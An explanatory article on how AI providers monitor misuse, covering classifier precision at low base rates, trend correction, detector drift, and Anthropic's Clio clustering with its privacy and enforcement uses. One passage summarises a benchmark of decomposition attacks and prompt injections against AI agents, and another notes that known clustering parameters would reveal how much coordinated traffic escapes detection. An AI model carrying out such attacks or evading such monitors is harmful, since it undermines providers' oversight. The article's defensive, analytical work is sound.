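# Monitoring AI Misuse in Aggregate and Acting Against Individual Users

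## Why a misuse detector can measure a trend and still be wrong about a person

Companies that offer large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, forbid uses such as fraud, malware and help with building weapons, and they scan their traffic for violations. They use the results to measure trends across all their users, such as whether attempts at fraud are becoming more common. They also use them to act against individual users, whom they may warn, ban or report to the police. The same error rates that make a detector accurate enough to track fraud across millions of accounts can also mean that nearly all the accounts it flags belong to innocent people.

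### How a provider watches its traffic

A misuse classifier is a model that scores a message, conversation or account for likely rule violations. The provider chooses a cut-off, and any score above it produces a flag. A flag gives the provider a reason to investigate but doesn't establish guilt. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that are themselves versions of Claude, the company's own model. Each is prompted or trained to spot one type of violation, and several run at once during a conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also describes classifiers that read a model's internal signals while it writes an answer, and automated systems that search for unsafe patterns across conversations.

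Some consequences are immediate and automatic. When a classifier flags possible spam or malware, Anthropic's system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it stops the answer. Measures against an account take longer. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older statement, describes thresholds that trigger automated actions and reviews, and a prioritised queue of cases for staff, who audit the automation and decide edge cases. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's and other models through its cloud service, starts with algorithms that look for signs of recurring abuse. The system may then select a sample of the customer's prompts and the model's answers. Other AI models review the sample by default, and authorised employees review it when necessary. If these steps confirm abuse above a threshold, Microsoft emails the customer and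 may limit or suspend access.

The same flags can feed very different decisions. OpenAI describes using one infrastructure for both its text and voice models to measure how common misuse is, detect abuse and enforce its policies. To measure misuse, a provider only has to count flags. This is aggregate analysis, the study of patterns across many conversations, reported without identifying anyone. Wrong flags don't undermine it as long as the provider can predict how many there will be. For flags to be useful as leads, misuse must be much more common among flagged conversations than in raw traffic, or reviewers will waste their time. A sanction rests on a claim about one person and is fair only if that claim is true.

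### What a flag is worth when misuse is rare

A reviewer looking at a flagged account would want to know the classifier's precision, the share of flagged accounts that are misusing the system. Precision depends on recall (the share of misusing accounts that the classifier flags), the false positive rate (the share of innocent accounts that it flags), and the base rate (the share of all accounts that are misusing the system). A developer can measure recall and the false positive rate on a test set of accounts whose status is already known, but cannot learn the base rate from it.

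The formula takes three steps. Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. A share π of all accounts is malicious and the classifier flags a fraction r of them, so true flags make up rπ of all accounts. The innocent share is 1 − π, of which the classifier flags a fraction f, so false flags make up f(1 − π). Dividing the true flags by all flags gives

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

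This is Bayes' rule, the general method for getting from the share of guilty accounts that are flagged to the share of flagged accounts that are guilty. Developers of monitors have begun to report the second share, called precision, directly. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test for monitors of AI models, gives precision at a chosen realistic base rate, because the mix of good and bad cases in a test set is artificial.

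Suppose a service has 100 million accounts and 1 in 10,000 is malicious, for a total of 10,000. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 9,000 of the malicious accounts and 999,900 of the 99,990,000 innocent ones. Only 9,000 of its roughly 1,009,000 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.9%, even though it classifies about 99% of all accounts correctly.

The low precision is mostly due to the low base rate. If 1 account in 100 were malicious, the same classifier would be right about nearly half of those it flagged. Although the provider cannot change its base rate, it can choose a stricter cut-off. If that cut recall to 50% and the false positive rate to 0.01%, the classifier would flag 5,000 malicious accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones. Precision would rise to a third, but the classifier would miss half the malicious accounts. Reviewing the original million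 flags at five minutes each would take 84,000 hours, or about 42 people working for a year, which is one reason human reviewers see only some of the flags.

A classifier that scores individual messages can have a much higher false positive rate per user than per message. If each innocent message has a 0.01% chance of being wrongly flagged, an innocent user who sends 100 messages has about a 1% chance of at least one false flag. A provider that acts on accounts therefore has to measure its error rate per account.

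### Error rates measured in October 2026

The 90% and 1% above are assumptions, but two papers from October 2026 suggest they are reasonable. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that screens messages on platforms with young users for six kinds of harm, including payment fraud, romance scams and bullying. The test set contains 2,332 synthetic messages and conversations in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of languages, about half of them harmful. Many of the harmless ones deliberately resemble harmful ones, such as a bank's genuine warning about fraud or a scam message with the harmful request removed. ImproveIT Solutions, which the vendor had engaged for the purpose, paid for the study. The vendor supplied free access and saw the manuscript only to correct factual errors.

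On the English cases, recall ranged from 84.9% to 94.1% depending on the type of harm, and the false positive rate ranged from 0% to 4.3%. Across all types combined, recall was 88.6% and the false positive rate was 1.3%. If 1 message in 100 is harmful, these rates imply that 18% to 36% of flags would be correct for the three types of harm where the service made any false positives. It made none for the other three, but the 115 to 118 harmless cases tested for each are too few to rule out a true false positive rate of 3.2%, at which only about one flag in five would be correct. Tuzhykov therefore also gives cautious lower bounds on precision, the share of flags that are correct. For social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up money or access, the lower bound is 8.3% if 1% of messages are harmful, 32.1% if 5% are, and 49.9% if 10% are.

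Ordinary traffic contains fewer near misses than this test set, so real precision could well be better. Recall may be worse in practice, since two families of AI models wrote nearly all the cases and recall fell to 67.9% on a small control set from a third family. The service also caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of bystanders' reports of harm to someone else, though the test did not use the service's special settings for such reports. A flag on a bystander's report correctly identifies harm, but acting against the bystander's account would punish the wrong person.

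Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, studied AI agents, models that carry out tasks step by step with tools such as email and web search. Their roughly 6,200 transcripts cover two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an incoming email, and the agent obeys it. The difference matters for enforcement because the account holder is often the victim of a prompt injection.

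The study compared 17 monitor set-ups, allowing each to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. Most caught between 78% and 96% of the harmful decompositions. One monitor, which read the whole conversation and judged the intent of the tasks together, did very well on decompositions but no better than chance on injections. When instructed to judge the agent's current action instead, it caught 94.3% of the decompositions and 99.7% of the injections. By Bayes' rule, with a 94.3% detection rate and the full 10% false-positive rate, only 8.7% of flagged transcripts would be harmful if 1 transcript in 100 were harmful. If 1 in 10,000 were harmful, that share would fall below 0.1%, or about one correct flag in a thousand. The 10% allowance is suitable for comparing monitors but would be very generous on a live service.

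Monitors can flag a conversation even when the model refused the harmful request. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful transcripts up to a certain point and then had the model refuse, which gave 1,644 "refusal twins". When the refusal came at the first harmful step, nothing harmful happened, so they count any flag as a false positive. On most of the models that ran them, the action-judging monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these twins. Whether those flags are errors depends on what the provider is measuring. It should count refused requests if it wants to know how often people attempt misuse, but not if it wants to know how much harm its model did. A case against a user has to make clear whether the allegation is attempted misuse or harm that the model did.

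Monitors also tended to flag conversations too early. In harmful decompositions, the first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal in only 14% to 50% of cases, mostly because the monitor had already flagged a preparatory step. A flag on preparation is weaker evidence about the person, even if the conversation later becomes harmful. These results all come from synthetic data. A single model wrote the agents' replies and simulated the tools, and AI raters marked where the harm began in the decompositions.

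### The same detector as a measuring instrument

None of this stops the classifier in the worked example from tracking misuse across the whole population. The flag rate, the share of all accounts that get a flag, is rπ + f(1 − π), which rearranges to f + (r − f)π. Solving for the base rate gives

estimated base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for AI models that grade other models' output. In the example, the flag rate is 1.0089%. Subtracting 1% leaves 0.0089%, and dividing by 0.89 gives 0.01%, the true rate of 1 in 10,000. The formula gives the right total even though nobody knows which 9,000 of the million flags are correct.

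If misuse doubles, the classifier flags 18,000 malicious accounts and 999,800 innocent ones, and the flag rate rises to 1.0178%. The rise is small, but chance would almost never produce it. A count of a million independent flags typically varies by about its square root, or 1,000, and the difference between two such counts varies by about 1,400. The increase is 8,900 flags, roughly six standard errors. The provider can detect this change without knowing the false positive rate, as long as that rate stays the same, because the false positives nearly cancel when one period's count is subtracted from the next.

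Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the model rewrite the last answer in past ChatGPT conversations and used automatic labels to estimate how often the new answers broke its content rules. For harassment, the estimate was about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns. OpenAI warns that such labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour but still considers them useful for showing the direction of a change. It also simulated the old model's answers in the same way and compared the two sets of results, so that errors common to both would cancel out. Because the labels applied to the model's answers, they could not show which users had misbehaved.

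### When the error rate moves

The weak point is the assumption that the false positive rate stays constant. If it rises from 1.00% to 1.01% while misuse stays the same, the classifier flags about 10,000 more innocent accounts, and the flag rate rises to 1.0189%, slightly higher than if misuse had doubled.

| What happened | True flags | False flags | Flag rate | Estimated base rate, assuming 1.00% false positives | Precision |
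|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 9,000 | 999,900 | 1.0089% | 1.0 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Misuse doubled | 18,000 | 999,800 | 1.0178% | 2.0 in 10,000 | 1.8% |
| False positive rate rose to 1.01% | 9,000 | 1,009,899 | 1.0189% | 2.1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

More traffic does not help, because a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain. The provider has to measure the false positive rate, and estimating it with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take nearly a million accounts verified as innocent.

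The false positive rates of real detectors drift by far more than that. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built at Reflection AI that uses a model's internal activity to detect help with hacking. At the same cut-off, the classifier flagged 5.44% of the harmless transcripts in the paper's main test set but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. At those rates, if 1 in 500 sessions changed from ordinary coding to the kind of harmless work in the test set, the overall false positive rate would rise by about 0.01 percentage points, which equals the entire drift in the table.

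Software updates can have the same effect. Tuzhykov reran the test set on the next day's release of the screening service, which used the same model behind a changed interface layer. The false positive rate rose from 1.6% to 2.4%. The size of the increase is uncertain because it reflects a net change of only ten messages, and because Tuzhykov also gave the service the channel type for most messages in this run. The rate also rose among the messages sent exactly as before.

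News events can also create a false trend in a detector's flags. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration developed a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. On hundreds of synthetic test prompts, it caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and produced no false positives. In live traffic, events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of those conversations. A provider that only counted flags in those weeks could have mistakenly reported a surge of interest in building nuclear weapons.

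The correction can also fail more visibly. If the true false positive rate in the example fell to 0.99% and the provider kept subtracting 1%, the estimated base rate would be negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that this happens whenever the flag rate is below the assumed false positive rate. When recall is barely higher than the false positive rate, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result becomes unstable. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that caught about a fifth of the known failure patterns of AI agents in commercial use. It flagged nothing in one batch, and no formula can estimate what it missed from zero flags.

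*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Pinterest runs every day to estimate what share of views goes to forbidden content. The platform's risk classifiers only influence which items enter the daily sample, and an AI model then labels them. Items with high risk scores are more likely to be sampled, so each one counts for proportionally less in the total. If the risk classifier gets worse, the estimate becomes noisier but not systematically higher or lower. In a simulation with a badly degraded classifier, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth while the margin of error grew by 63%. In production, the method can typically detect a change of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next.

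This removes the classifier's drift but leaves the labelling model's. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of views go to forbidden content, about half of the violations measured by a labeller with a 0.1% false positive rate are false. Before they accept a sudden rise, they therefore label the same sample again and send the most influential items to human experts. They use the labels only for measurement, not to act against any user or post. An AI provider could also keep measurement separate from enforcement, but it would have to read, or let a model read, a sample of private conversations, which is more intrusive than sampling images that people have posted.

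### From a flag to a case against an account

A provider needs more evidence than a flag to make a decision about one account, and odds make it easy to work out how much more. A base rate of 1 in 10,000 means the odds that an account is malicious are 1 to 9,999. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how often it turns up among malicious accounts divided by how often it turns up among innocent ones. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. The example classifier flags 90% of malicious accounts and 1% of innocent ones, so a flag has a ratio of 90. The odds become 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111, which is the same 0.9% probability as before.

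The likelihood ratio explains why a detector that catches fewer cases can still produce more reliable flags. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of AI tools that check academic papers for invented references, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4% at a base rate of 2%, so 24 of every 25 flags were false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught fewer invented references but reached a precision of 9.3% because it raised far fewer false alarms. Those figures imply likelihood ratios of about 2 for GPT-5.1 and 5 for Gemini, and a flag with a ratio of 2 should barely change one's belief about whether a reference is invented.

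To be 90% sure about a flagged account in the worked example, the provider needs further evidence that, taken together, is about 1,000 times as common among flagged offenders as among people flagged by mistake. A payment card already tied to a fraud might qualify, as might working malware from the conversation that later appears on a victim's computer. Whether 90% is enough depends on how much the measure would harm a user who had done nothing wrong.

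More flags on the same account are easy to collect, but they add less evidence than independent flags would, because an innocent user who has set off the classifier once is more likely than other innocent users to set it off again. If the flags were independent, a second one would multiply the odds by 90 again and bring the probability to 45%, and a third would bring it to 98.6%. But a novelist who writes about poisonings will trip the same classifier every week, and so will a teacher who runs a course on computer security.

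A small number of such users is enough to invalidate the calculation. Suppose that about 100,000 of the wrongly flagged accounts, a tenth of the total, belong to users whose ordinary work triggers the classifier every time, and that the remaining false flags fall at random. Two flags now pick out 8,100 malicious accounts and about 108,000 innocent ones, so the probability that an account flagged twice is malicious is 7%, compared with 45% when flags were assumed to be independent. A third flag leaves the probability at 7%, because nearly all the innocent accounts still in the pool belong to users whose ordinary work triggers the classifier, and they are flagged at least as reliably as the malicious accounts.

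Running the classifier again on the same text is even less informative. When Tuzhykov sent every message through the screening service three times, the decision changed between runs in only 3.2% of cases, so a mistaken flag will usually recur. According to an older description of Microsoft's monitoring, human review follows a pattern of harmful content in a customer's traffic, judged by its frequency and severity. Frequency is a sensible way to order a review queue, but it will also put innocent users near the top if they habitually write things that the classifier wrongly flags.

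Evidence helps when it could have come out differently if the innocent explanation were true. Reading the flagged conversations side by side sometimes provides such evidence. Anthropic resolved its nuclear false alarms this way. A second system summarised several flagged conversations together and, with that added context, correctly recognised them as talk about the news.

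## Clio: finding patterns without reading conversations

A classifier can only look for kinds of misuse that its developers have already thought of. In December 2024 Anthropic published the design of Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", which starts from the conversations instead. Clio sorts a large sample of them into groups by subject, and staff check short descriptions of the groups for anything suspicious. Anthropic calls this approach bottom-up, unlike the top-down filters that safety teams usually build. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) reported that the company hoped other developers would adopt similar tools.

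*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) gave the first detailed public account of such a system, including the wording of most of its prompts. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) still describes that system as the only well-documented one that makes strong privacy claims and has been used in practice.

Much of that use is research. Anthropic's first Economic Index, a study of which occupations use Claude, drew on about a million conversations from one week, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies with Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. But Anthropic also uses Clio to find accounts that break its rules, and when it does, it removes some of the protections that keep the research anonymous.

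### From conversations to clusters

A Clio run starts with a sample of conversations. Tamkin and colleagues used a million conversations from one week in October 2024, drawn from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, for their overview of what people do with Claude. An analyst interested in one subject can first have a small model answer a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics, and keep only the ones that match.

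Clio then extracts attributes of each conversation, which the paper calls facets. Ordinary code computes the simple ones, such as the number of turns. For the others, a model reads the conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user was asking for overall. In 2024 this was Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model. Its instructions were to answer in no more than two sentences, to leave out names, places and other identifying details, and to assume neither good nor bad faith. An analyst can combine facets to see, for instance, which subjects are unusually common in Japanese conversations.

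To group the answers, Clio turns each one into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then runs k-means, a standard grouping algorithm. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns every embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Each round reduces the total

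sum over all conversations i of ‖xᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎‖²

where xᵢ is the embedding of conversation i and μ₍ᵢ₎ is the centre of its cluster. Every conversation lands in exactly one cluster, however badly it fits there. Tamkin and colleagues found that kinds of conversation shade into one another, so the borders between clusters are partly arbitrary. They choose k according to the size of the sample, and it can run to many thousands, but they keep the exact values secret. Someone who knew them could work out how much coordinated traffic would pass without forming a cluster of its own.

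A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2024 version, names the clusters. For each cluster, it reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from inside and the 50 closest from outside, then writes a name of up to ten words and a two-sentence description. The outside summaries help it identify what distinguishes the cluster.

Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It gathers similar clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to the category that fits best, and renames each category to match what ended up in it. The process repeats until only a few dozen categories or fewer remain at the top. The number of clusters shrinks by about the same factor at each step. With L levels, that factor is

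(number at the top / number at the bottom)^(1/(L − 1))

so a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top has about 100 in the middle.

Clio's clusters lose detail at each higher level of the hierarchy. In a demonstration on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, one user had asked why their group of players in an online game would want to compete while the best groups were online. Clio accurately placed the conversation in a bottom-level cluster about competitive gaming strategy. The middle category covered gaming and "sports business strategies", and the top one covered creating and analysing media and entertainment, so an analyst looking only at the top level could not tell that anyone had asked this question.

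Analysts can view the results as a map or a tree and colour them by any facet, such as the share of requests that Claude refused. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, assuming the conversations average 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Of that, $45 pays for the small model to read the conversations.

### How accurate the clusters are

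To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages, spread over 20 known subjects such as financial planning. Clio grouped the chats into small clusters of its own, then assigned each cluster to whichever of the 20 subjects fitted best. It put 94% of the chats under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was 95.4% in English and 92.7% in Georgian, the language with the lowest accuracy.

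Clio's developers repeated the test with 19,488 synthetic chats about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, and accuracy fell to 84%. They attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which affected both the synthetic chats and the sorting, and partly to overlap between the 18 categories in this set. Some of the errors may therefore come from the test rather than from Clio. Still, about one chat in six was placed in the wrong category, on the kind of material that matters most for enforcement.

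Staff also checked Clio's work on real conversations, judging 93 of 100 randomly chosen summaries accurate, and 98 of 100 summaries of conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. In a review of 5,904 cluster assignments, an average of 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. The main problem with the summaries was that the model left out some requests from long conversations on several topics, usually keeping the more harmful ones. This helps an analyst searching for abuse, but the summary can be misleading about what the user was mostly doing.

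All these tests concern the subject of a conversation and provide little evidence about the accuracy of Clio's judgements. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) tells outside researchers not to cite the published accuracy figures for clusters that describe Claude's behaviour or a user's emotional state. It also warns that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". The prompts instruct the model to slightly prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so the tool favours recall over precision and may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation and provides no way to answer "nothing", Claude will find a fault in all of them.

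Cluster sizes are also unreliable measurements. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and one kind of behaviour may be split across several. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to estimate how common something is, and clusters to understand what those categories contain. Clio can't replace the corrected flag rate for tracking misuse, because a cluster whose boundaries change with each run has no stable error rate. It is more useful for discovering kinds of misuse that nobody had been counting.

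### Keeping individuals out of the results

In research runs, Clio has four layers of privacy protection. First, the model that summarizes each conversation is told to leave out private details. Second, Clio discards any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few different accounts. It needs both minimums because one person can easily have hundreds of conversations. Third, the model that describes the clusters is also told to leave out private details. Fourth, another model reads each description and removes the cluster if the description reveals too much.

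This last model, the auditor, uses a scale from 1 to 5. A description that could single out an individual or a very small group gets a 1, and one that could identify a particular organisation or community gets a 2. A description that narrows the possibilities to a few thousand people or more gets at least a 3 and passes. The scale measures whether a description identifies people, regardless of how sensitive it is. One example in the auditor's prompt describes a user's severe suicidal thoughts and gets a 5, because nothing in it indicates who the user was.

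Tamkin and colleagues thought it was difficult to give free-text descriptions a mathematical guarantee of privacy, so they relied on layers of protection and tested them. They applied the auditor's scale at three stages of a run on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, meaning they scored 1 or 2. After the first summary, the share fell to about 1.5%. Nearly all the cluster descriptions, the only part analysts see in a research run, scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

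The test is evidence that the leak rate is low, but it cannot show that the rate is zero. If clusters averaged 100 conversations, as in the paper's cost estimate, 5,000 conversations would yield only about 50 descriptions. Finding no failures among 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The paper's list of experimental runs gives the sample as 25,000 conversations, which would lower that limit to 1.2% on the same assumption. The same auditor is also used for both the filtering and the test, so a private detail it doesn't recognise would get past both. It did classify 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. The examples meant to fail were real cluster descriptions with fictional private details subtly added.

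In the 2026 pilot, researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each received the clusters from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's staff first read every description and redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters. They kept most of the descriptions of misuse but took out those that explained how users had got around the safeguards. Anthropic then gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the material it was about to publish. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the software's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially.

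Annamalai and colleagues tested a local copy of Clio on synthetic medical conversations and showed that it can leak private information about a targeted user despite its layered protections. They do not think the Imperial audit rules out such leaks. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and told them it was exploring better filtering and tighter access, but in its own threat model it treats such attacks as far too difficult for what an attacker would gain.

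### What changes in a safety run

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it switches off two of the four privacy layers, the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit. It also keeps the link between clusters and accounts.

| | Research runs | Safety runs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum numbers of accounts and conversations per cluster | Yes | No |
| Automated audit of cluster descriptions | Yes | No |
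| Results can be linked to accounts | No | Yes |
| Who can see the results | Analysts, and outsiders if Anthropic publishes them | A small number of authorised staff |
| Traffic covered in 2024 | Free and Pro users of Claude.ai | The same, plus some customers who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface |

Clio's privacy protections can hinder safety investigations. A minimum cluster size, which protects small groups of ordinary users from exposure, would also hide small groups of offenders. An audit that deletes any cluster whose description points to a particular website or organisation could delete the cluster an investigator most needs. Without the link to accounts, staff could learn that someone was running a spam operation but could do nothing to stop it. Anthropic excludes some accounts even from safety runs, including those of trusted organisations with agreements that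 it will keep none of their data.

None of the privacy results above apply to safety runs. Tamkin and colleagues measured private information in cluster descriptions for research, the Imperial specialists examined published clusters, and Anthropic's threat model explicitly excludes the company's internal use of the tool. Privacy in a safety run depends mainly on who has access and whether they follow the rules.

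Nobody reads the conversations in a research run, but in a safety run, designated members of the Trust and Safety team may read some of them once a cluster looks suspicious. Tamkin and colleagues say this happens in a secure environment with strict privacy controls. Clio still reduces how much these reviewers read. Without it, they could look for unfamiliar kinds of abuse only by reading conversations at random, nearly all of them from people who had done nothing wrong.

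### Bans that began with a cluster

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases in which a suspicious cluster led Anthropic to remove accounts. In the first, a large cluster contained requests from many accounts for keywords on the same topic, of the kind website owners use to rank higher in search results. Anthropic's announcement of the tool, *Clio* (2024), dates the discovery to late September 2024 and describes the accounts as an automated network producing spam. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic removed the accounts because its investigation concluded that someone was operating them together, which its policy forbids.

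In the second case, many accounts were using the same complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Here the content itself broke the rules, but Anthropic says it generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation of this kind. It removed these because they were coordinated. In the third case, several accounts had unusually high traffic, and their owners turned out to be reselling access to Claude without permission.

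A classifier that scores one conversation at a time could not have found the first network, since each conversation was innocent. Simple text matching would also have missed some of the accounts, because several groups varied their wording enough to evade it. Clio still grouped them because it compares meanings.

The same feature makes the evidence against any one account weaker than it might look. Many unconnected people work in online marketing and ask for keywords, and users copy popular role-play prompts from one another. A shared subject, or even a shared prompt, is therefore a reason to look for signs of common control, such as accounts created together or paid for by the same person. In the keyword case, the requests themselves were acceptable, so the justification for removing accounts depended entirely on those signs. An unconnected marketer whom Anthropic had included by mistake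 would have lost an account over acceptable requests. Tamkin and colleagues say that staff investigated further before removing anyone, but they don't describe what the investigation found or how many accounts were involved, so outsiders have to take it on trust that the accounts were automated and run together. If they were, the response seems proportionate, since removing them stops the operation and deprives no ordinary user of the service.

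Anthropic also used Clio when it expected trouble but did not know what kind. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. It then ran Clio on a large sample of the conversations that used the feature and took action against some accounts. Before the US elections that November, it ran Clio on conversations about politics and voting, and staff reviewed the clusters. Many were harmless, such as requests to explain how the political system works. Staff investigated the others by running Clio again and reading a limited amount of material, and they removed accounts where they thought it was justified.

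Before the elections, people feared disinformation and impersonated candidates. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was more ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its rules also prohibited. The monitoring may have deterred interference, or Anthropic may simply have found little to remove, and the published account doesn't make clear which. It does show that a search for a serious harm can lead to action against people for less serious violations.

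### Using clusters to check the classifiers

Clio can also help find systematic errors in the classifiers that flag individual conversations. Tamkin and colleagues took 500,000 random conversations from two weeks in late 2024 and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each was, from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (explicit threats or illegal activity). They then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell together perfectly.

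The ratings accounted for about half of the variation in flag rates between clusters, by the usual reading of a correlation. Agreement about individual conversations could be considerably weaker, because averaging over a cluster smooths out disagreements about its members. The correlation therefore can't be used to estimate how often a flag on a particular user is correct. Comparing the ratings with the flags was more useful for finding clusters where the two disagreed.

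Some clusters had many flags but low ratings. The classifiers often flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because the personal information in a CV made the request look like an attempt to track someone down. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security and networks, conversations about choosing profile pictures, and combat statistics for monsters in the fantasy role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons.

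These real users have the same problem as the novelist, whose ordinary work keeps setting off the same classifier. Clio can reveal such groups without anyone inspecting an individual account, and the obvious remedy, correcting the classifier, applies to the whole group at once. Evidence about a group suits this sort of decision because the provider doesn't have to judge whether any one member is guilty.

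Other clusters had high ratings but few flags. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. These percentages would measure recall only if every conversation in the cluster broke the rules, and we can't tell that from the cluster's name. Even when the classifiers missed a violation, Claude may have refused the request or another safeguard may have stopped it.

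The comparison treats the model's ratings as correct. To justify this, Tamkin and colleagues had people rate 200 conversations on the same scale. The rank correlation between the human and model ratings was 0.84, so the two put the conversations in a similar order. But the safety tools had already flagged half of the 200, and a mixture of flagged and random conversations is easier to rank than ordinary traffic, where nearly everything is harmless. If the model and the classifiers make the same mistake about some kind of conversation, their scores will agree and the comparison will miss it. A disagreement shows people where to look, but they still have to decide which of the two was wrong.

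### What a cluster cannot establish

Clio needs a pattern across many conversations, so it's poor at finding rare events. A single conversation in which someone seeks help with a weapon will probably end up in a cluster about chemistry. This is a serious gap, because one case of extreme misuse could do more harm than a network of spammers. Clio also can't show that a kind of misuse is absent, because the models may misread slang or sarcasm, the clustering may scatter related conversations, and offenders may disguise what they are doing or keep their volume low.

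Intent is even harder to determine, because Clio works from what a user wrote, and a user can misrepresent their purpose or split a harmful task between several AI services. Clio also has no information about what happens after the conversation, such as whether anyone posted the spam.

For these reasons Tamkin and colleagues describe Clio's output as preliminary leads that need further checking. In 2024 Anthropic's policy was to take no automatic action against accounts based on clusters alone. In a cluster with one conversation from each of 1,000 accounts, a 3% error rate would mean that about 30 did not clearly belong there. But most of the risk of wrongly acting against users comes from the other 970, because a conversation can belong in a cluster about a suspicious subject without breaking a rule, as when a lawyer or a victim asks about the same fraud as an offender.

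Anthropic built a separate tool to examine individual users. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described it in February 2025 in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A model summarises each interaction, and a second pass combines the summaries, usually those of a single user, into a report on the overall pattern. In their example, a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website might be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and only the pattern over many interactions can distinguish the two.

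The report on a user cites particular interactions, which reviewers read together with a random sample of others before deciding on a warning or a ban. When staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals, they found 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm. The reports on whole users were harder to check because they contain more inference. Only the Safeguards team, which enforces Anthropic's rules, uses this tool. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) differs from a study of trends because its case studies concern particular offenders, whom the company found partly with Clio and partly with these account-level summaries.

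### One tool for research and enforcement

A user might accept anonymous research on their conversations and still object to a tool that can find them and close their account. Clio uses mostly the same system for both purposes, and Anthropic decides which settings apply. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse such a system to monitor people inappropriately, and that some users may find its existence invasive. During development, they consulted civil-society groups and discussed government access to the data, among other subjects.

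Anthropic's main reply is that Clio's research and safety uses are separate. In its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the company says that research runs never analyse any individual's behaviour and give employees no access to raw conversations. It describes the safety tool as "a different version" whose results only a small number of authorised staff can see. Tamkin and colleagues add that Anthropic limits the data it collects and how long it keeps them. They also argue that clustering software was already widely available, and that publishing the design was better than using it in secret.

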